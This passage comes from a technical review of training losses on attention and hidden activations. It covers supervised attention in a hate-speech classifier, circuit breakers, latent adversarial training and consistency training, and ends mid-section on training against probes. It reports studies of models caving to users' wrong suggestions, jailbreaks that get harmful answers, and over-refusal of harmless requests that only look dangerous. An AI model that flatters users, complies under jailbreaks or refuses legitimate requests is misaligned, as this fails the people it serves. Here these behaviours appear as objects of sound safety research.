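Accuracy barely changed. Supervised Rational Attention labeled 69.6 percent of test posts correctly, against 69.0 percent for a plain BERT classifier. Across the eleven weights, accuracy ranged from 67.4 to 70.0 percent with no clear trend. Eilertsen and colleagues also report 81.4 percent after removing 335 posts with questionable labels, but reviewers had looked for bad labels only among the posts the classifier got wrong, and removing those would improve any classifier's score.

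Overall accuracy can hide a change in which posts the classifier gets wrong. Three further measures therefore cover posts that mention identity groups. Each is an AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a random toxic post a higher score than a random normal one, combined across groups:

- The subgroup measure compares toxic and normal posts that mention the same group.
- The false-positive measure compares normal posts that mention the group with toxic posts that don't. It is low if the classifier mistakes harmless mentions of the group for abuse.
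- The false-negative measure compares toxic posts that mention the group with normal posts that don't. It is low if the classifier misses abuse aimed at the group.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Subgroup | False-positive | False-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT, published earlier | 0.690 | 0.762 | 0.709 | 0.757 |
| BERT with an older attention loss, published earlier | 0.698 | 0.807 | 0.745 | 0.763 |
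| BERT first trained to predict the marked words, published earlier | 0.704 | 0.815 | 0.748 | 0.854 |
| Supervised Rational Attention, main result | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.718 | 0.835 |
| Same method, comparison of weights: weight 0 | 0.684 | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.817 |
| Same method, comparison of weights: weight 10 | 0.695 | 0.712 | 0.721 | 0.819 |

The main result looks like a substantial side effect when the classifier is compared with plain BERT. The classifier misses less abuse aimed at identity groups, but it is worse at telling toxic from normal posts about the same group. A different decision threshold can't explain this, because AUROC depends only on how the classifier ranks posts. A general rise in the scores of all posts that mention a group can't explain it either, because that would raise the false-negative measure and lower the false-positive one but leave the subgroup measure unchanged.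 The two classifiers must therefore rank posts about the same group differently.

The one-sided loss is a possible cause. It trains the head to find the marked words, which can include slurs and group names, in offensive and hateful posts, but gives the head no target in normal posts about the same groups. The head may attend to the same words in normal posts and raise their scores. In one harmless post with a reclaimed slur, the head put 99 percent of its attention on the slur, although the classifier still labeled the post correctly. Eilertsen and colleagues didn't train a version that also had targets for normal posts, so this explanation is untested.

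The attention loss explains little of the difference between these results and plain BERT's. The plain BERT figures come from the 2021 work that introduced the dataset, not from a matched control. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained their own classifier with the weight of the attention loss set to zero, it already scored 0.717 on the subgroup measure and 0.817 on the false-negative measure. Raising the weight to 10 changed each of the three measures by less than 0.005, not much more than they varied between random seeds. About nine-tenths of the apparent loss on the subgroup measure, and nearly all of the apparent gain on the false-negative measure, must come from other differences in how the two teams trained and tested their classifiers.

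Results with the older attention loss also suggest that supervising attention does not generally worsen ranking. In the 2021 work, adding that loss to BERT raised all three measures, including the subgroup measure, which went from 0.762 to 0.807. The classifier that first learned to predict the marked words did even better.

An attention loss might change a classifier's confidence even where it doesn't change the answer. One test post compares admitting refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop, and its correct label is hateful. With the attention loss given a weight of zero, the classifier called the post offensive with 90 percent confidence. With a weight of 10, it gave the same wrong answer with 60 percent confidence, and its probability for "hateful" rose from 7 to 39 percent. This improves the Brier score for this post, but Eilertsen and colleagues chose the post as an illustration,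 so it doesn't show a general trend.

### When attention matches but the decision doesn't

A head that attends to the marked words may have little influence on the decision, since the classifier can still use the other 143 heads. One test is to delete the words a head attends to most and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. It fell by 0.417 with Supervised Rational Attention and by 0.447 with the published plain BERT. The supervised head's attention matched the words people marked much more closely, but the words it attended to most were no more important to the classifier's answer.

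Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar gap when they planted misleading shortcuts in a dataset. Adding training losses on the models' explanations increased the average share of measured importance on the relevant evidence by up to 14 percentage points, but raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. To find out whether a model has stopped using a shortcut, a developer therefore has to test its answers on cases where the shortcut fails.

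A successor to Supervised Rational Attention uses a different set of marked words, those that express a moral judgment, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales*, Vargas, Trager and colleagues (2026) trained it on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments. With their stronger model, accuracy on hate speech rose from 90.3 to 91.1 percent. The subgroup measure fell from 0.938 to 0.930, the false-positive measure from 0.972 to 0.969 and the false-negative measure from 0.937 to 0.920.

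Vargas and colleagues describe fairness as stable, which is reasonable for a test of about 700 comments, only some of which mention any one group. The gain in accuracy amounts to six comments, and the weight on the attention loss was only 0.001, so much of the difference may be chance. The false-negative measure fell here but was higher for Supervised Rational Attention than for plain BERT, so the results don't show a side effect common to both methods.

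### Other tasks, with little or no loss of accuracy

Stacey and colleagues ran a much stronger test of whether human marks help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People had explained the right answer for all three relations, so the loss covered all three. Supervising three attention heads in BERT's last layer raised accuracy from 89.77 to 90.17 percent, averaged over 25 random seeds. On a test set where common grammatical shortcuts give the wrong answer, accuracy rose from 56.8 to 58.4 percent.

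As a control, shuffling the target attention within each sentence lowered accuracy to 89.50 percent, slightly below that of the model without any attention loss. The gain therefore came from the marks themselves. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the marks added only 0.1 points.

Human gaze can replace marked words when the input is an image. Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues (2025), in *ChartGaze*, tracked the eyes of 32 people as they answered yes-or-no questions about charts. They then fine-tuned four vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with and without a loss that pulled attention toward the places where people had looked. (Gaze recordings can also help to write reasoning traces for a model to imitate, which is a different kind of training.)

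| Model | Accuracy without the attention loss | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| ChartGemma-3B | 72.5% | 72.7% |

The first three gains in the table are statistically significant. The attention loss also changed what InternVL2-8B relied on. Masking the parts of the chart that people had looked at lowered accuracy by 8.0 points in the model trained with the attention loss and by 5.2 points in the model trained without it. Both models then scored near 60 percent, so masking removed the advantage from the attention loss.

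These gains depended on the details of the loss. In TinyLLaVA, three other attention losses gave accuracies between 60.4 and 62.4 percent, slightly below the 62.6 percent without any attention loss. Two of the three still clearly brought attention closer to human gaze. Blurring the gaze maps more heavily gave the best match to human gaze but an accuracy of 61.5 percent, so a developer who picked the version with the best attention score would have chosen a less accurate model.

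Salamatian and colleagues score the answers by accuracy alone, so a change in the decision threshold could account for some of the gain. For example, if half of the right answers are yes, a model with a sensitivity (d') of 0.93 that says yes to only 30 percent of the questions is about 65.4 percent accurate. If training only moved its threshold to the midpoint, its accuracy would rise to 67.9 percent, the same level InternVL2-8B reached. The masking test suggests that more than the threshold changed, but a count of yes answers would help to show whether a threshold shift contributed to the gain.

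In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The training data recorded where people directed their attention in 10,000 photographs. Knights updated only the attention parameters, about a third of the model, and penalized changes to the classification token's final activation. The layer that turns this activation into a label stayed fixed, so the penalty directly discouraged changes in the model's answers.

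Accuracy stayed essentially the same on ordinary photographs, corrupted ones and objects in unusual positions. The Bayes factors were 222, 243 and 89, meaning the results were that many times more likely if accuracy had not changed than if it had. A control model trained on the attention maps of the wrong photographs matched human attention less well, so the main model learned something from the correct maps.

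The change in attention was also small. Knights measured how widely attention spread across the image, and training closed only about a tenth of the gap between the model and people. The experiment shows that light supervision with a strong anchor can leave accuracy intact, but it is weaker evidence about supervision strong enough to make the model attend as people do.

Knights tried a similar procedure on ResNet-50, an older kind of image network without attention heads, and accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights takes this as a sign that transformers are better suited to such training because their attention is a separate component. But the ResNet run also used a different stand-in for attention, a different weight on the loss and a different set of trainable layers. The training also failed to bring that stand-in closer to human attention, and the correlation between them fell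 from 0.39 to 0.11. The result shows that such training can greatly reduce accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the type of network caused the drop.

### Changing attention without training

Training with an attention loss can change parts of a model unrelated to the supervised head. Researchers can isolate the effect of attention by overwriting a trained model's attention weights as it runs. The model's parameters stay the same, so any change in the answers comes from the new attention pattern.

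Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, redirected attention in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that tends to answer yes whatever the image shows. Such models often give most of their attention to the fixed text that comes before the image. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they set the attention on this text to zero and moved it to the image and the question, in proportion to what each already had.

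After attention was moved to the image and question, the model answered yes less often on all six main test sets. On HallusionBench, where yes is the correct answer 42 percent of the time, the share of yes answers fell from 89.8 to 59.6 percent. Removing the same attention without reassigning it left the share at 89.3 percent.

The published accuracies and yes-rates are enough to calculate d' and the criterion (c), with yes as the positive answer:

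| Test set | Yes-rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 44.7% → 32.6% | 83.7% → 88.4% | 2.21 → 2.30 | −0.28 → 0.28 |
| HallusionBench | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 0.22 → 0.26 | −1.30 → −0.27 |
| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 1.67 → 1.59 | 0.28 → 0.75 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 1.05 → 0.93 | −1.21 → −0.48 |
| SugarCrepe | 92.0% → 85.7% | 57.5% → 62.8% | 1.60 → 1.55 | −1.82 → −1.39 |
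| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 0.84 → 0.51 | −1.82 → −0.71 |

The criterion rose on every test set, while sensitivity (d') rose slightly on two and fell on four. Accuracy improved on the five test sets where the model had said yes too often, but fell by six points on MME, where it had said yes too rarely. Chan and colleagues suggest that the new attention pattern gives the model access to finer detail in the image, but that should have raised d', which fell on most of the test sets. The estimates are least reliable where the model said yes to nearly everything, as on Winoground, because d' then depends heavily on the assumption of two bell curves with the same spread. Even so, most of the benefit seems to come from correcting the threshold.

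Attention can also determine how much a model defers to the user. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. Models often gave up a right answer when the cue suggested a wrong one, which the researchers call caving. In Gemma-2-2b, multiplying attention to the cue by 0.1 in every layer removed 75 percent of the caving caused by the cue. When the cue suggested the right answer, the same change removed 76 percent of the accuracy gained from the cue. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 85 and 60 percent.

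Turning attention down thus made the models less responsive to the user's suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. An attention loss that trains a model to ignore such cues could also make it less responsive to correct suggestions. Gemma-2-2b already adjusted poorly to how reliable a cue was. When the user said they knew nothing about the topic and were almost certainly wrong, the model still chose the suggested option 71 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent without the cue.

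Ordinary training can change attention enough to alter behavior, even when the loss has no attention term. Gupta and colleagues compared versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Cues such as a suggested answer had a stronger effect after that stage. When the researchers ran each version with its counterpart's attention patterns in six middle layers, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61 to 73 percent of the way to the counterpart's level. Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the change.

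Changing attention only at the heads that looked most relevant, those in later layers that attend strongly to the letter of the suggested option, didn't bring Tulu's behavior any closer to the other version's. In OLMo, it produced less than half of the difference. This may help explain why supervising a single head changed so little in the hate-speech classifier. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, changed every head in eight layers.

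### The missing evidence on calibration

No published study seems to compare calibration between training runs that differ only in whether they use an attention loss. Liu (2026), in *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback*, uses "calibrating" to mean moving attention toward the words that matter for a task, and judges the method by accuracy and a related score. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examines calibration, but in models trained on written explanations. It notes that the earlier work it reviews had not studied how such explanations affect calibration.

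*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) comes closest. It trains image classifiers with boxes that show where the object is and reports calibration scores, but it guides the classifier's evidence toward the boxes without a loss on attention weights. Other training choices can also affect calibration. In the paper's comparison runs, focal loss and label smoothing, two common variants of the ordinary classification loss, gave almost the same accuracy (74.3 and 74.2 percent) but expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.112 and 0.212.

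Ordinary fine-tuning can do as much damage to calibration. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard supervised fine-tuning raised the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points, compared with 9.1 points for a method that adjusts the learning rate during training. Calibration also depends considerably on the number of training examples, according to *Confident in a Confidence Score*. The zero-weight run therefore needs the same classification loss, learning rate and amount of data as the main run.

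An attention loss could affect the model's confidence. A head that attends to a few words averages fewer vectors than one that attends to the whole text, so its output may be larger and vary more between inputs. Later layers could turn that into more extreme probabilities, or training could compensate for it.

The hate-speech experiment would be an easy place to find out. Its classifiers, trained at eleven weights on the attention loss, already produce a probability for each label on 1,922 test posts. Anyone with those probabilities could calculate the ECE and Brier score at each weight without further training. Only a control with shuffled masks, like the one Stacey and colleagues used, would need new training runs.

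## Moving hidden activations directly

Developers have mostly used representation losses, which act on activations rather than attention weights, to make models safer. A model may refuse a plain harmful request but answer the same request inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusal training. If the model can no longer form the activations that lead to a harmful answer, the wording of the prompt should matter less.

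### Circuit breakers

The best-known method of this kind comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It uses a frozen copy of the original model and a second copy that trains through a small set of added weights. The training data consists of a circuit-breaker set of harmful text and a retain set of text on which the model should stay as it is. Each training step runs both copies on a batch from each set. The rerouting loss compares the two copies' activations on the harmful text at layers 10 and 20, and the retain loss compares their activations on the retain set.

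With $h_0$ for the original model's activation and $h_\theta$ for the trained model's, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_0\cdot h_\theta}{\|h_0\|\,\|h_\theta\|}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\|h_0-h_\theta\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The rerouting loss therefore reaches zero as soon as the new activation is perpendicular to the old one. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

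$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain loss starts with zero weight and ends with the same weight as the rerouting loss. Training lasts 150 steps, which takes about 20 minutes on one processor.

The method worked well on the attacks Zou and colleagues tried. Averaged over direct requests and nine kinds of attack, the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent in Mistral-7B and from 38.1 to 3.8 percent in Llama-3-8B. General ability hardly changed. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 percent in Mistral and went from 68.8 to 68.3 percent in Llama-3. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, each model lost less than 0.1 points.

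To measure over-refusal, the researchers took 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After training, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent and Llama-3's from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. Mistral's increase of seven prompts could be chance, but Llama-3's, from 11 prompts to 31, is too large for that. However, the researchers counted the original models' refusals by searching for refusal phrases, while for the trained models they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, which picks up broken text. Some of the additional "refusals" may therefore be nonsense.

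This loss is likely to produce broken text. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so an activation ten times as long has the same rerouting loss. The retain loss limits length only on the retain set. Zou and colleagues found that the lengths, or norms, of the activations often grew dramatically on harmful text, although the loss doesn't require this. When they gave Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations changed direction and grew from layer 10 onward before the model had generated anything. In a separate test, Mistral began a harmful answer and then switched to meaningless text.

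The later layers receive unusually long vectors in unfamiliar directions, and they aren't trained to turn these vectors into a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting the change in activations, stopping the model there and showing a standard message.

### Harder tests of over-refusal

Ordinary conversations with a chatbot include few requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a process, so they reveal little about how a model handles them. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit breakers with other defenses on three sets of these harmless requests, and also measured how often a range of attacks produced harmful output. One of the other defenses was DPO, whose loss depends only on the model's outputs.

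Their averages are enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity (d') and the criterion (c), if every reply to an attack that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal:

| Model and training | Attacks that succeeded | Look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 46.1% | 13.5% | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | 9.3% | 37.5% | 1.64 | −0.50 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 16.9% | 59.7% | 0.71 | −0.60 |
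| Llama-3-8B, original | 13.7% | 40.3% | 1.34 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 7.5% | 45.2% | 1.56 | −0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 5.2% | 55.9% | 1.48 | −0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 18.1% | 15.1% | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers | 16.9% | 15.6% | 1.97 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 6.3% | 56.8% | 1.36 | −0.85 |

In Mistral, circuit breakers lowered the criterion by a full unit, and refusals of look-alikes nearly tripled. The increase on WildChat was only 1.4 points. Llama-3 changed less, but it already refused 40 percent of the look-alikes. In Qwen2.5, over-refusal stayed flat because the training barely affected the model, and attacks still succeeded almost as often as before.

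Circuit breakers also raised d' in Mistral and Llama-3, so the training did more than make these models refuse more often. These values are approximate because only the harmful prompts came with attacks, and broken text in reply to an attack counts as a refusal here.

DPO increased over-refusal more than circuit breakers did in all three models, and it lowered d' in two of them. So over-refusal isn't unique to training on internals. The runs weren't matched for KL divergence, so they can't show which kind of loss has smaller side effects at equal strength.

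A developer who checked only general ability would have missed this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral scored 59.0 percent with circuit breakers and 59.1 percent without them. Llama-3 scored 63.8 percent with and without circuit breakers.

### Training under altered activations

Instead of giving activations a target, a developer can disturb them during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training does this in two alternating steps. One step looks for a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model most likely to answer a harmful request. The other updates the weights so that the model refuses in spite of the change:

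$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid \text{harmful prompt},\ h+\delta)$$

This loss scores only the text of the reply, but the model has to produce that text from altered activations.

Refusal-ablation training changes a more specific part of the activations. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in activation space, and removing that component tends to make the model comply. One such method, DeepRefusal, removes the component at random layers and tokens during training and rewards the model for refusing without it.

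Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that this only strengthens one mechanism and that a safe model should have several independent ones. Their method runs for ten rounds. In each round, they identify a direction on which refusal currently depends. While the model processes harmful prompts, they remove that direction and all those from earlier rounds, and they train the model to refuse without any of them. The loss is

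$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid \text{harmful prompt, directions removed})+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta\right)$$

The KL anchor applies to harmless prompts, with nothing removed. These prompts include 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 from XSTest that only look harmful. The original model generated the responses in the training data, so the refusals keep its usual style.

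Coalson and Hong compared the three methods on five models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The averages over those models are:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Look-alikes answered | Ordinary requests answered | General accuracy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 6.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 5.9 |
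| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 62.8% | 5.8 |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 62.9% | 6.3 |

Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal both lowered the answer rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by more than 30 percentage points, while general accuracy fell by about one point or less. Conversation quality also fell more than accuracy suggests, with MT-Bench scores down by 0.7 and 0.8 points out of 10.

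Fail-Closed Alignment did less damage, but its published compliance rate of 88.5 percent understates the damage because it averages the look-alikes with ordinary requests, which nearly every model answers. On the look-alikes alone, average compliance fell by almost 13 points. The change varied a lot by model. Compliance fell from 72 to 46 percent for Llama-2-7B and from 100 to 76 percent for Gemma-2-9B, but rose from 94 to 96 percent for Qwen2.5-14B.

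There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. The test used only 50 look-alikes, and they came from the same set as the 200 used in training. Coalson and Hong also identified refusals by their wording, so a reply that changed the subject would count as an answer.

The extra refusals could be a side effect of the redundancy. Coalson and Hong added each learned direction separately to the trained Llama-3-8B's activations on ordinary requests. With each of three of the ten directions, the model answered fewer than 10 percent of the requests. A model with several independent triggers for refusal may set one off by mistake more often, although no experiment has tested this.

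Limiting how far the weights can move may help. When Coalson and Hong trained only a small set of added weights, about 5 percent of the total, Gemma-2-9B's combined compliance rate was 94.4 percent, compared with 86.1 percent under full training. Attacks succeeded about as often in both cases.

### The same activations with and without a wrapper

Models often behave well until something irrelevant appears in the prompt. They may agree with a wrong answer because the user mentioned it, which researchers call sycophancy, or comply with a harmful request when a jailbreak surrounds it with role-play or other distracting text. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used activation consistency training to teach Google's Gemma and Gemini models to process such prompts as if the irrelevant text weren't there.

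They first checked whether matching activations would help. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question and copied them into the model while it read the wrapped version. The share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49 to 86 percent. Copying the activations of a single layer raised it only to 65 percent.

The training loss asks the model to produce the clean activations by itself:

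$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\right\|^2$$

$\theta_0$ is the original weights, and the average is over all layers $l$ and the tokens $t$ at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Training on all token positions made the models' behavior unstable. For jailbreaks, the researchers used only requests that the original model refused when clean but answered when wrapped.

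As a comparison, they trained the same models on similar pairs with a loss on outputs only. In that version, the model learns to reproduce, word for word, the reply it gave to the clean prompt. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash, over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless look-alikes, give these estimates:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Look-alikes refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
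| None | 57.5% | 6.2% | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 11.7% | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 24.5% | 2.27 | −0.45 |

Irpan and colleagues conclude that activation consistency training had "virtually no impact on benign refusals". That is a fair summary for the four Gemma models. In Gemma 2 27B, for example, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 71.3 to 13.5 percent after training, while the model answered slightly more of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

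Gemini's results are less reassuring. On XSTest, the share of answered requests fell from 89.5 to 81.4 percent, a difference of seven out of 86 prompts, which may be chance. Activation training caused less over-refusal than output training, but a simpler explanation is that it changed Gemini less. Its criterion fell by about 0.4 and its sensitivity barely rose. Output training moved the criterion three times as far, but also made the model much better at separating the two kinds of request. Part of the over-refusal from output training came from the choice of checkpoint, since some milder settings caused fewer refusals but improved safety less.

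Training against sycophancy had mixed effects on general ability. MMLU accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.9 points in three Gemma models, but fell from 61.0 to 58.6 percent in Gemma 2 2B and from 90.3 to 87.8 percent in Gemini. Both declines are larger than the sampling error.

The two losses also led to different kinds of refusal. Gemini trained on outputs tended to refuse jailbreaks directly. After activation training, it more often explained its refusal or dodged the request, for instance by playing the role the jailbreak assigned but giving no usable instructions. This fits the activation loss, which applies only to the prompt and gives the model no reply to copy. Irpan and colleagues identified refusals with a judge model instead of searching for refusal phrases. On a sample of difficult cases, the judge agreed with them 79 percent of the time about whether a harmless request had been refused.

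Activation consistency needs a clean prompt that corresponds closely to the wrapped one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests it where no such prompt exists. Gemma-3-27B tends to write increasingly distressed-sounding replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The researchers trained the model to match its activations late in such a conversation to those on the opening question alone. Distressed-sounding replies became more common whether they matched the residual stream, the feedforward layers or the attention weights.

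The model's earlier answers and the user's rejections have no counterpart in the clean prompt, so the loss doesn't define what a calm reply to them would look like. Training on calm replies did lower the average distress score, from 4.50 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 10, but as a side effect, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a separate test rose from 49 to 87 percent. The model may have learned to stay calm and keep helping even when a request is dangerous.

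Training on activations to fix one problem can also affect another. After Gemma-3-27B was trained to resist sycophancy by matching feedforward activations, its distress score rose from 4.50 to 5.91, although the training included no distress conversations. MMLU accuracy did not reveal this side effect, since it stayed within 1.6 points of the original for every model and method in the sycophancy experiments.

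The same training can have opposite effects on two models. Training to match attention weights cut the success rate of harmful requests from 51 to 23 percent in Gemma-3-4B but raised it from 6 to 27 percent in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B refused almost all harmful requests before training, which left only 65 suitable prompts for 500 training steps. A consistency loss may have little room to improve a model that already behaves well, and more room to make it worse.

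### Why refusal spreads to look-alikes

The refusals in these experiments spread mainly to requests that resemble harmful ones. The arithmetic of gradient descent explains why. Let $s(x)$ be a score for how likely the model is to refuse prompt $x$. A training step that raises this score changes the weights in the direction of its gradient, $\nabla_\theta s(x)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the score of any other prompt $x'$ changes by about

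$$\Delta s(x')\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta s(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta s(x)$$

The dot product of the two gradients measures how similar the two prompts are from the model's perspective. If both scores depend on the same weights in the same way, training on one prompt also changes the other's score. Suppose a training step raises the score of a request about hurting someone by 0.5. If the Python question's similarity to that request is 80 percent of the request's similarity to itself, the question's score rises by 0.4. For a recipe request at 10 percent, the score rises by only 0.05.

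*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated these similarities while training models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. It compared 25 harmful prompts, 25 look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes started high and stayed roughly constant, so the training never taught the models to treat them differently. Refusals of both rose together, and the models refused more than 20 percent of the look-alikes. In the smallest model, the refusal probability was briefly about 10 percent even for a question about how hurricanes form.

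Lu and colleagues studied ordinary refusal training, but the same arithmetic applies when the loss moves an activation instead of a refusal score, because the update still goes through shared weights. Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence about the activations. They trained probes to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and the probes mostly classified look-alikes as harmful. Activations on look-alikes also had a higher cosine similarity to activations on harmful prompts than activations on ordinary prompts did. A loss that turns harmful activations away from their original direction would therefore probably turn the activations on look-alikes too, though nobody has yet tracked this during circuit-breaker training.

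### What protected examples can and cannot prevent

Retain sets and KL anchors both rely on protected examples, which are prompts on which the loss penalizes change. Like refusal, this protection spreads to similar prompts. Protecting some ordinary conversations therefore helps protect others, which helps explain why general ability survives so well. The Python question gets much less protection because it resembles the harmful prompts more than it resembles ordinary conversation.

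Protecting look-alikes with a KL anchor helps more. Coalson and Hong varied the anchor's weight $\lambda$ in Gemma-2-2B, with the 200 look-alikes included in the anchor's data. Without the anchor, the model answered 40.8 percent of harmless requests, averaged over look-alikes and ordinary instructions. With a weight of 2, it answered 94.5 percent, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.1 to 1.8 percent.

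Adding look-alikes to the training data doesn't always have such a large effect. Lu and colleagues added XSTest prompts to their refusal training and tested the models on several over-refusal sets. On OR-Bench, a large set of look-alikes, the share of prompts answered rose from 34 to 53 percent in Qwen2.5-7B but stayed at 59 percent in Llama-3-8B. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 26 percent of the prompts in XSTest, even though it had trained on prompts from that set. While the added examples trained the model to refuse less, the 1,000 harmful examples were still training the same weights to refuse.

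Lu and colleagues then tried to reduce the similarity itself. Before the refusal training, they trained the model with a representation loss that pushes harmful prompts and look-alikes apart at a middle layer. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71 percent of OR-Bench and Llama-3-8B answered 85 percent, with almost no drop in safety. But as a side effect, the representation loss reduced the model's knowledge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 45 to 39 percent on one set of science questions and from 56 to 51 percent on another.

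Another option is to train less on the harmful examples that most resemble look-alikes. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving each harmful example $i$ in a batch the weight

$$w_i=\operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(-\cos(h_i,\bar h)/\tau\right)$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation on look-alikes and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. They also changed the retain set so that some refusals came after the start of a harmful answer, which gave the model more context before it refused. With both changes, Llama-3-8B refused 25.4 percent of look-alikes, fewer than the original model's 40.3 percent. Attacks succeeded 8.6 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for plain circuit breakers.

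It is less clear whether the weighting caused the improvement. The weights in a batch add up to one, and the published formula then averages over the batch again. With four examples per batch, this cuts the whole rerouting loss to about a quarter. In Mistral-7B, the best balance between safety and over-refusal came from the highest $\tau$ tested, at which the weights are nearly equal. Refusals on one set of look-alikes fell from 50 to 30 percent, but the success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 11 to 26 percent. Weaker training alone could explain much of both changes. A control with equal weights and the same total would show whether the weighting itself helps.

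Protected examples also can't correct the original model's mistakes, because a retain loss or KL anchor holds the model to its earlier behavior. If the original Llama-3-8B refuses 40 percent of look-alikes, a perfect anchor on those prompts would preserve all of those refusals. Llama-2-7B refused many harmless requests from the start, so for that model Coalson and Hong replaced the anchor with ordinary training on helpful answers.

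To preserve proper refusals in Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues also added examples of them to the retain set. Leaving these examples out reduced average attack success from 2.5 to 0.6 percent, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score. They also removed the users' requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept only the harmful answers. The rerouting loss then acts on the production of harmful text, so the model can still recognize and decline a harmful request in its usual way.

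Developers can't use examples from the retain set to test how the model treats new requests. Zou and colleagues' retain set included XSTest, so a good XSTest score for their models would mostly show that the retain loss had worked. Developers need a separate set of look-alikes for testing, preferably from a different source, because prompts from the same source are likely to share topics and wording with those in the retain set.

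## Training through a probe

Circuit breakers turn harmful activations away from their original direction without measuring whether the new ones are less harmful. A probe can give a harmfulness score, and gradient descent can lower that score directly. Wehner and Fritz did this with a frozen toxicity probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, uses probes as the only signal of the desired behavior and compares frozen probes with refitted ones. The researchers trained two models against harmfulness probes and a third against dishonesty probes. The targeted behavior became less common in all three, but the first two often produced broken text in place of harmful answers, while the third stayed coherent.

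### The training loop

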